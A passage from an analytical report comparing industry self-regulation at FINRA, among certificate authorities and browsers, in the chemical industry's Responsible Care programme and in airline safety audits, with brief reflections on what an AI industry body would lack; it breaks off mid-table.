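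FINRA has also been slow to use one of its newer powers, which lets it warn investors about high-risk brokerages by labelling them "restricted". Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, and it used only public information, so some of the 13 may not have deserved the label. Still, the fact that FINRA labelled none suggests that it was reluctant to use the power.

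Members have the opposite complaint. On 30 June 2026, FINRA released a review of its enforcement by two outside experts, who made 24 recommendations. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* notes that many of the recommendations address long-standing objections from firms. For example, FINRA would consult a firm before demanding information, and a neutral decision-maker would hear firms' objections to demands they consider excessive. Bennett and the firms could both be right, since an investigation can be slow and intrusive even when the resulting fine is small.

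### Expulsion and the Constitution

The SEC supervises both FINRA's rules and its penalties. Under the original Act, a new rule took effect 30 days after the association filed it, unless the SEC objected. The SEC could also strike out existing rules, reduce a penalty it found excessive or oppressive, and remove officers who wilfully failed to enforce the rules.

A dealer had 60 days to ask the SEC to review a penalty, and applying put the penalty on hold until the SEC decided. Congress ended this automatic delay in 1975. FINRA could then expel a firm while the firm's appeal to the SEC was pending, unless the SEC stepped in.

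The change became important when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities. FINRA accuses the brokerage of stealing more than $54 million from its clients by charging excessive fees and converting their securities without authorisation. It also accuses Alpine of then violating a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times. Alpine denies the accusations, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to FINRA's Authority* (2025). Alpine sued FINRA, arguing among other things that a private corporation was unlawfully wielding government power.

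In a November 2024 opinion by Judge Millett, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave Alpine part of what it wanted by barring FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) explains that the three judges agreed on this but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority. The ruling was preliminary, and the majority did not decide whether the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers apply to FINRA.

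Alpine's successful argument relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may exercise government power only if a public agency supervises it. An expelled broker has to close almost at once, so winning before the SEC a year later could be too late to save the business. Judge Walker, who would have gone further than his colleagues, described Alpine as "required by law to put itself at Finra's mercy". Alpine would have had a weaker case against a voluntary body that it could lawfully leave.

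On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The same day, FINRA filed proposed rule changes that would give firms facing certain penalties more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings* describes the filing as an effort to protect FINRA from similar challenges. The Court's refusal left FINRA's structure intact but settled none of the constitutional questions, so another firm can raise them.

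Reviewing an expulsion before it takes effect protects firms that FINRA has treated unfairly, but it also lets guilty firms stay in business longer. This delay weakens the threat of expulsion most for firms that value immediate profits far more than later ones.

### The missing eighths

NASD's worst failure involved some of its most important members. NASD owned Nasdaq, an electronic market where dealers called market makers post a price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. They earn the difference, called the spread, for standing ready to trade. In the early 1990s, they generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar.

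*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple's, market makers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Quoting in quarters kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, although eighths would have allowed 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250, when the loss might have been $125.

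Christie and Schultz found that neither the amount of trading nor other common influences on spreads could explain the pattern, and they raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, and market makers in several of the largest shares began to quote odd eighths almost immediately. Spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs are very unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly, so an understanding among them is the most likely explanation.

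In August 1996, the SEC published its own investigation, which concluded that market makers had followed a pricing convention and harassed dealers who broke it, and that NASD had failed to police them adequately. The market makers had too much influence over how NASD regulated them. NASD accepted a censure and agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on stronger oversight. It also separated its regulatory staff from the business of running Nasdaq, and the SEC required more diversity on governing boards, with seats reserved for the public, as Thomas recounts.

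Market makers informally pressured one another to avoid quotes in odd eighths. No NASD rule required this, and the Maloney Act would have prohibited such a rule. Nuclear executives used the same sort of peer pressure to get weak plants repaired, but market makers used it to overcharge investors. Two academics exposed the practice because anyone with the data could study the quotes. Nobody outside the nuclear industry could have studied INPO's grades in the same way, because they were confidential.

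The Maloney Act allowed the SEC to go much further than censure and suspend or revoke the registration of an association that failed to enforce its own rules. But by 1996 the law required thousands of dealers to belong to such an association, and NASD was the only one they could join. Closing it would have thrown the market into confusion, so NASD had little reason to fear that the SEC would do so. A small club is in much the same position when expelling its largest member would do the club too much harm.

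### Which powers came from services and which from law

The stock exchanges gained their authority from a service they provided themselves. NASD's hold over its early members was also commercial, but it came from the discounts that members gave one another. NASD only had to stop members from giving those discounts to outsiders. An association whose own services are modest can therefore gain considerable power if its members depend on trading with one another.

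But NASD needed Congress's permission to use that power, because an agreement among competitors to deny outsiders a discount might well have broken antitrust law. The Maloney Act expressly allowed the discount rule and overrode any conflicting federal law then in force. The SEC's backing also gave members some protection against unfair treatment, which may have made them more willing to accept discipline.

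The investment bankers' association of 1912 drew on much the same industry as NASD but never gained power to enforce its standards. It is a useful but imperfect comparison, because the Depression had changed what investors and politicians would tolerate by the time NASD appeared. The 1962 membership figures are better evidence that the discount mattered, since most firms had joined by choice and some of those that stayed out had little use for the discount.

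Since 1983, a statute has required securities dealers to belong to an industry body. FINRA still provides services to its members. In 2025 it sent firms 240,000 report cards on their compliance and identified more than 550 websites that impersonated members or their brokers. These services probably make firms more willing to cooperate, but firms would have to join even if they didn't want them. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, therefore asks Congress to make membership compulsory for frontier developers.

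## Website certificates: public incident reports and removal by browsers

Federal law requires securities dealers to belong to FINRA, but the companies that issue website certificates follow their industry's rules mainly because they can no longer sell certificates to public websites if browser makers stop trusting them.

A website certificate is a digital file that ties a site's address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the address, and adds a digital signature that would reveal any tampering. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks this signature before it treats the connection as secure. Without this check, someone else could pose as the bank and read whatever the customer typed.

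The browser cannot tell whether a certificate authority does its checks properly, so the browser's maker supplies a list of authorities to trust, called a root store. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for a place on Chrome's list. If a site's certificate comes from an authority not on the list, visitors can get an error page instead of the site.

A certificate authority that browsers trust can normally issue a certificate for any web address, even one whose owner has never dealt with it, so one careless authority puts the whole web at risk. Website owners have little reason to consider this risk when they choose an authority, but they need a certificate that every major browser accepts. If one big browser stops trusting an authority, that authority's customers must switch to a competitor or lose visitors. The authority can still issue certificates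 for companies' internal networks, where each company decides which certificates its computers accept.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Certificate authorities and browser makers set up the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 and adopted its first guidelines two years later (CA/Browser Forum, 2013). Its *Bylaws* describe a voluntary gathering with "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A new rule needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the votes of browser makers and other software suppliers, so neither side can pass a rule alone. In 2022 the Forum had 54 authorities and 11 software suppliers as members.

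The Forum cannot stop anyone from issuing certificates. Browser makers can exclude an authority through their root programmes, the teams that decide which authorities go on each list. Google makes the Forum's rules binding by requiring every authority on Chrome's list to follow the latest version and to undergo a full audit each year. It also adds its own rules, such as a limit, from September 2027, of normally two root certificates per authority on Chrome's list. The authorities can block a rule in the Forum but not in Google's own policy.

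### How an incident report works

The root programmes share a database of authorities, the Common CA Database (CCADB), and a procedure for reporting errors. Under CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), last revised in March 2026, an authority must report any failure to follow its own published policies, the Forum's rules or a root programme's rules. It must also report any problems its auditors find.

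A reportable incident can be as small as a sentence missing from a policy document. In 2026, a user posting for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt reported that the authority's policy document did not say that it followed Google's policy, a statement Google had required since 15 June (aaron, 2026).

Once an authority becomes aware of a failure, it has 72 hours to post at least a preliminary report on Bugzilla, a public bug tracker. In the report, the authority must say how many certificates are known to be affected and whether it has contained the problem. An outsider with good evidence can file the first report instead, and the authority then has 72 hours to respond. The authority may report a dangerous security flaw privately at first, but must publish the report once the danger has passed.

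The certificate authority must file a full report within 14 days of the first disclosure. The report includes a timeline, a list of the affected certificates that are still valid and an account of similar incidents over at least the past two years. It also has a section headed "Where we got lucky", which describes anything that limited the damage by chance.

The authority must also work out the root cause. One method in the guidelines is to keep asking why. If a certificate contains the wrong company name, the first answer might be that an employee mistyped it. The next might be that the software did not check the entry against the company register, and the third that managers had postponed this feature to save money. Retraining the employee would not fix the underlying problem. For each cause, the authority must promise a specific remedy, with a due date and a way to measure whether it worked.

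Anyone, including researchers and rival authorities, can then ask questions, and the authority must respond within seven days. When it has finished the promised work and answered the questions, it posts a summary and asks for the report to be closed. A moderator makes a final call for comments before closing it. If the authority misses a deadline for cancelling faulty certificates, it must file a separate report about the delay. In *CFCA*, songxinlei disclosed on behalf of one authority that its full report on an earlier incident had arrived 14 days late.

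Google wants this process to become routine. Its security team told the Forum in a 2024 presentation, *Chrome Browser Update*, that incident reporting should be "boring". CCADB likewise says that the quality of an authority's reports matters more than the number it files.

Unlike nuclear plants, certificate authorities have to describe their failures in public. This is probably partly because a report about faulty certificates reveals few trade secrets. Authorities also know that outsiders may find the faulty certificates anyway.

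### Public logs and the chance of detection

Outsiders find improperly issued certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that authorities issue. An authority sends a near-final version of a certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as proof of the entry. Since June 2026, Google has required authorities to do this before issuing the certificate. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered, and a researcher can look for entries that break a rule.

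Logs are especially good at exposing repeated errors. Suppose an outsider has a 1 in 500 chance of noticing each faulty certificate, independently of the others. If a software fault produces 1,000 of them, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 86 per cent. In the simple model of a member's decision to comply, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 86 per cent increases the highest cost that a patient firm will accept from 3.1 to 8.9.

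A log does not show how the authority checked the applicant. CCADB's guidelines give the example of a faulty checking method that leaves no trace in the certificate. Outsiders could not work out which certificates it had affected without relying on the authority, its auditors and persistent questioning.

*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) relays Google's account of an investigation into Symantec, a large American security company. The investigation began with 127 suspect certificates, but Symantec's answers to each set of questions revealed a bigger problem, until the total reached at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly.

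### Five removals

The dates in this table come from the browser makers' own announcements. For Symantec, the notice runs from Google's final plan.

| Authority | Announcement | Last date for new certificates | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | End of August 2011 | Immediate | Rejected at once, apart from a brief exemption |
| Symantec | 27 July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Rejected in April and October 2018 |
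| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Accepted until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Accepted until they expired |

Hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for other organisations' websites, including Google's. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar from its Firefox browser. First, DigiNotar had discovered some of the forged certificates six weeks earlier but had not told Mozilla, although one of them was for a Mozilla site. Second, DigiNotar's records were so poor that nobody could tell how many forgeries existed. DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* later put the number above 500. Third, attackers were already using some of the forged certificates.

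DigiNotar's honest customers had to find another supplier immediately. The Dutch government used some DigiNotar certificates and at first persuaded Mozilla to exempt them. After auditing DigiNotar, the government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption within days. Firefox could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another authority had also vouched for DigiNotar, so on 6 September Mozilla set Firefox to reject DigiNotar's certificates explicitly (Mozilla, 2011).

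Symantec had already been in trouble over an incident in 2015, though its certificates were not linked to any known wave of attacks. Google accused the company of knowing about its partners' failures and repeatedly failing to disclose them. Before the removal took full effect, Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build a new system that browsers would trust, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

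Google's complaint about Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, was less dramatic. Its announcement, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), describes six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, all documented in public incident reports. The announcement is unlikely to have been a surprise, since *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) had described the company's difficulties with Mozilla and other root programmes a few hours earlier.

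Google asks whether a certificate authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reproduces a statement in which Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events behind Google's decision had no security implications. Those events may have harmed nobody, but an authority that does not fix small errors may be slow to deal with a large one.

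Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives much the same reasons for removing Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary. It cites broken rules and unmet commitments but no particular disaster. Their customers had two months to prepare. Those affected included websites with certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan.

### Making a large authority removable

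In early 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates. Two years later its share had fallen, but its certificates still accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks that Firefox performed. Google thought this figure greatly overstated the likely disruption because it counted busy websites many times. Even so, if browsers had rejected Symantec's certificates overnight, visitors to many websites would have seen error pages.

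Google feared that people who saw so many errors would learn to ignore security warnings. It also expected users to blame their browser if no other browser showed the errors. Symantec might therefore have seemed too big to exclude, much as NASD was too big for the SEC to close.

In March 2017 Google proposed to solve this by accepting Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods. After four months of public discussion, it settled on a simpler timetable. Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Symantec's old system in December 2017. In April 2018 it would reject certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging every certificate, and in October 2018 it would reject the rest from the old system.

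The timetable left users exposed to risky certificates for longer. Markham, writing for Mozilla, had proposed rejecting the oldest ones in December 2017, but Google chose the following April, partly because many companies avoid changing their computer systems around the end of the year. Customers who replaced an old certificate with another from Symantec's existing system had to replace it again before October.

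Google introduced even the final block gradually. According to *Symantec Legacy PKI*, by Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's underlying software, the block first reached a small percentage of users and then spread to everyone over several weeks. Many sites had replaced their certificates earlier, while the block was running in a test version of Chrome.

For Entrust and the two authorities that followed it, Google used a gentler method that depends on the logs. Chrome accepts their certificates only if the earliest log timestamp falls before the cut-off. The date an authority writes in a certificate would be less reliable because a dishonest authority could backdate it.

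Chrome rejects certificates that the authority issues after the cut-off but accepts older ones until they expire, so customers can wait until then to switch. If certificates last a year and expire at an even rate, about a twelfth of customers have to switch each month. The sanction falls mostly on the authority and would disable few websites, so Google can credibly threaten to use it.

Google can also apply the method to only part of an authority's business. After Google reported a breach in 2026, Firmaprofesional agreed to let Chrome stop accepting new certificates in one of its certificate families after 30 September. It did not ask for an exemption.

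### Errors, concealment and broken promises

None of the five authorities was removed for a single error that it had reported promptly and fixed. DigiNotar and Symantec had kept quiet about serious problems. Google's announcements about the other three describe repeated failures and broken promises, but do not accuse those authorities of hiding anything.

The best comparison is with Comodo, another certificate authority that issued forged certificates in 2011. Comodo detected and contained the problem and told Mozilla immediately, and Mozilla continued to trust it. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement thought Mozilla should have removed Comodo too, and one recalled that it had made a similar mistake before. Another replied that removing it would teach authorities to hide their mistakes. Comodo's candour may not have been the only reason Mozilla kept it, because Comodo was also a big authority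 and Mozilla had no way to remove one gradually in 2011.

The severity of an incident also mattered. Mozilla would have had good reason to act against DigiNotar even if the company had disclosed its breach on the first day, because nobody knew how many forged certificates were in circulation. Five removals cannot show how many authorities with equally poor records stayed on browsers' trusted lists.

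Certificate authorities that report their own errors do not get the formal protection that aviation gives to some people who report. Google used Entrust's own incident reports as evidence against it. An authority will still report an error if hiding it is riskier. For example, if browsers removed authorities after 1 per cent of reported errors and half of the concealed errors that were discovered, an authority that cared only about avoiding removal should report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 2 per cent. If browsers instead removed authorities after half of all reported errors, it would have no reason to report unless discovery was certain.

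### Who can overrule a browser maker

Google decides which certificate authorities to include or remove "at its sole discretion", according to its *Apply for Inclusion*. Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, objected to this kind of power. He called Mozilla "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and wanted outsiders to decide the case while another authority temporarily took over DigiNotar's work.

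Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He wrote that a temporary replacement would not have helped, because an unknown number of forged certificates were already in use. He also argued that leaving DigiNotar in place would endanger many more people than removing it would harm.

Veditz was persuasive about the emergency, but his point about choosing another browser is weaker for Chrome, which is the world's most widely used browser according to DIGITIMES. A certificate authority that Chrome rejects cannot survive on Firefox users alone, because public websites have to work in both browsers. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so the authorities it removes from Chrome are its competitors. Its announcements give no sign that it removed them to win their customers, but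 an independent appeal process would make it easier to trust Google's motives. The certificate industry has no public agency that reviews removals, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

Publicity provides some of the missing accountability. Anyone can read an authority's incident reports and judge whether Google's complaints are fair. Google changed its plan for Symantec after public discussion. The final version resembled Dawber's idea in that an independent company would issue certificates while Symantec rebuilt its system. The root programmes also consult the public on their reporting rules. Dickson (2024) did so on their behalf in *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines*.

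Some browser makers have been less open. Google noted in 2017 that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced its decisions about trust before carrying them out. Even when a decision is public from the start, critics can only try to persuade the browser maker to change it.

### What AI lacks

The AI industry has no equivalent of browser makers, which stand between certificate authorities and the public. Developers offer many of their models through their own websites and apps, and no third party's software checks that a model is on an approved list before it answers. Cloud providers could refuse to host a developer's models, but some build competing models or have invested in the developer, so those providers would not be neutral.

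Switching would also be harder for customers. A website owner can replace an Entrust certificate with another that does the same job, but a business that has built its products around one AI model may have to rewrite and retest them for another. A cloud provider that dropped a leading model would probably face far more complaints than Google did when it dropped Entrust, which makes the threat to drop one less credible.

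AI also has no equivalent of certificate logs. Anyone can inspect a certificate and, for many rules, tell quickly whether it complies. AI developers could publish a log of the models they train and the safety tests they run, which would let outsiders notice a missing test. Outsiders would still have trouble judging a test's quality, just as they cannot tell from a certificate how carefully the authority checked the applicant.

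Google could phase out Entrust gently because every certificate has an expiry date. Downloaded copies of an AI model have no such date, so a ban on a developer's new models would leave the old ones in use for as long as anyone wanted to run them.

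## Chemical makers: a safety programme without penalties

Browser makers remove certificate authorities that keep breaking the rules, but the main trade association of American chemical companies ran a safety programme for more than a decade without expelling any member for poor performance. Federal law makes factories report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could check whether the programme's members polluted less than other companies.

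The programme was a response to the 1984 chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

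The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and companies had to take part to remain members.

### What members promised

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes on subjects such as pollution, worker safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

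Each year, every member graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. At first, members had no deadline for putting the codes into practice. Only a consultant, who added up the results for the whole membership, knew how each company was doing.

One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had several reasons to ask for so little. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations depend on their members' dues and constantly worry about losing them. A company that resigned would still benefit from much of the association's lobbying. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another, and the chemical makers had no equivalent of the Maloney Act to protect them.

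The association became a little stricter in the 1990s. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began telling a board committee which companies were behind. Staff and board members urged those companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly left the association. Members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked whether a company had, for instance, a plan for chemical spills on the road, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

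### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These companies were large and owned about a third of the factories.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the government's thresholds for reporting an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a factory would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and branch of the industry, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score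 was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. It stopped being significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That method removes lasting differences between companies, such as unusually dirty products, but its estimate of the programme's effect depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

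The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined. This before-and-after comparison is weaker than the one between members and non-members after 1990, because it has only a short baseline from before the programme.

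Companies that joined the programme in 1990 tended to be bigger, more specialised in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students which company and brand names they recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and to pollute more than other companies of their size in the same branch. This is what adverse selection predicts, though members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

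### Did the programme itself make members dirtier?

Companies chose whether to join, so the programme's own effect is hard to isolate. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies joined to get help because they were struggling to reduce pollution, and more effective than it was if they joined when they were about to clean up anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the factory under study. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has to do some of what Responsible Care requires, so joining would take less extra work. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything at its Louisiana plant. If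 plants like that one become cleaner or dirtier when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is a likely cause.

This method needs companies with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used a company's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed and the participation rate in its branch of the industry. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to nearly four years of cuts.

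The method's reliability depends on the assumption about Louisiana. If Dow invented a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it at both plants, membership would look better than it was, and the estimate of 15.9 per cent would be too low. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the estimate would be too high.

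The figure of 15.9 per cent is uncertain. An earlier version of the research, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent for toxicity-weighted air pollution. Neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

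### Cover for poor performers

A company could gain from membership without changing its factories. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) compares this benefit to insurance. After an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed the industry's accepted practices and had not been negligent. Companies with dirty or dangerous plants were the most likely to need that defence.

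The simple model of a member's decision to comply shows why the association had so little influence over its members. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a patient company (d = 0.9) and the association discovers three breaches in ten. If it never expels anyone, a purely self-interested company will spend nothing on compliance. If it expels one in thirty of the companies it catches, the company will spend up to 0.8. With auditors who caught every breach, that limit would rise to 2.3 at the same expulsion rate, but it would still be zero if the association expelled nobody.

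Large companies such as Dow and DuPont had reasons to comply even without the threat of penalties, since another disaster like Bhopal would hurt them no matter which company caused it. Lenox thinks the programme would probably have collapsed if they had left. Their efforts also made the programme's badge more credible, which made it more useful to members that did very little.

Lenox and Nash tested whether expelling members affects which companies join. Lenox reports that they compared programmes run by four trade associations, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Cleaner companies were more likely to join one of the programmes, but dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one other. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few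 to show that the expulsions were the reason, because the industries and their customers differed in many other ways.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to users, did expel members. Nash recounts that it suspended several members that missed a 1992 deadline for assessing themselves, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that would not send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It later expelled nine more for refusing site inspections, though it did not publish their names.

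The distributors' association could be strict because manufacturers cared about the results. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety, and their contracts let them inspect distributors' sites. A distributor with many suppliers faced a separate inspection by each, under a different procedure. The association's audit offered a single procedure that suppliers might accept, so members had a commercial reason to want it. Manufacturers also risked much less by dropping a distributor than the manufacturers' association risked by expelling a member.

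### Auditors without expulsions

Customers began to press the manufacturers too. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association tried to persuade the two carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit.

By 2002 the programme also needed a new purpose, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They could choose a combined audit that also satisfied ISO 14001. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,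 King mentions a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined whether the audits reduced emissions. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new federal rule, would cancel out. The study also used instrumental variables to account for companies' choice to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

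The audits may still have had some effect. Companies knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any that improved early would have made the change after 2005 look smaller. Some calculations in the 2013 draft showed members' emissions falling relative to other plants' in 2009 and 2010, which might mean that certification worked slowly. But the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. The draft also repeats the criticism that the threat of expulsion was not credible because the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance.

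### Benefits that emissions data miss

Defenders of Responsible Care can reply that it addressed more than toxic emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies. Some said the programme had hardly affected them, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. All 16 now audited the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. Nearly all had become more involved with people living near their plants. The companies were describing their own conduct, but the distributors' complaints about repeated inspections support what they said about audits.

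The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, again with instrumental variables, and found that membership reduced accidents, although the same researchers also found that it increased pollution. These findings can both be true because companies have different incentives in each case. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, so managers have good reason to follow free advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and the company usually has to pay to reduce them. Shared advice may therefore be enough to prevent accidents but far too little to reduce emissions.

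The programme was popular within the industry. By 2000 chemical makers in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had copied it. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research on emissions, an industry representative pointed out that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care. That recognition shows that the programme had improved the industry's standing with officials, but it is not evidence about the factories' emissions.

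Improving the industry's reputation could even have done some harm. Lenox told the newspaper that chemical companies had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If Responsible Care reassured the public without reducing emissions, it weakened that public pressure. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion of the industry without fixing the underlying problem.

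Researchers could test the programme only because the government collected comparable figures from members and non-members. Without similar figures on AI developers' safety tests, outsiders might not notice if a voluntary programme attracted the least careful developers.

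## Aviation: audits as a condition of membership, and protection for those who report

Unlike the chemical makers' association, the airlines' association has expelled members for noncompliance. It removed ten airlines that missed its safety audit deadlines. American aviation also has a reporting system that encourages cooperation by not punishing people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

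### An audit that partners wanted

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) began in 1945 with 57 airlines. IATA says it now has over 370 members, which carry about 85 per cent of the world's air traffic. It lobbies for airlines and has long run a clearing house where they settle debts with one another, so its members had reasons to belong before it introduced audits.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in September 2003. The audit was voluntary at first, as FlightGlobal notes. At least five auditors from an accredited outside company spend five or more days at the airline, checking it against more than 900 standards in areas such as flight operations, maintenance and cargo. An airline that corrects every shortcoming they find goes on a registry, and must repeat the audit to stay on it beyond two years.

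Airlines wanted a common audit because they sell seats on one another's flights, an arrangement called code-sharing. An airline that puts its name on a partner's flight needs to know that the partner is safe. An airline with ten partners might otherwise face ten inspections, but IOSA lets it share one result with all of them. IATA (2009) estimated that sharing had avoided almost 1,200 audits and saved $71 million, or about $59,000 per audit. Chemical distributors wanted a single inspection for much the same reason.

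Other organisations then gave airlines more reason to join the registry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let American airlines rely on IOSA when they checked foreign code-share partners. All three global airline alliances require it. By 2023, 14 countries had written it into their regulations and about 27 regulators had signed agreements to use it, according to IATA (2023). Of the 417 airlines on the registry that year, 107 did not belong to IATA. They went through the audit only to be registered, which suggests that demand from partners and regulators mattered at least as much as IATA's own services.

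### Three deadlines

In 2006 IATA made the audit a condition of membership and set three deadlines. An airline that missed one lost its membership 90 days later.

| Deadline | What the airline had to do | Memberships ended | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
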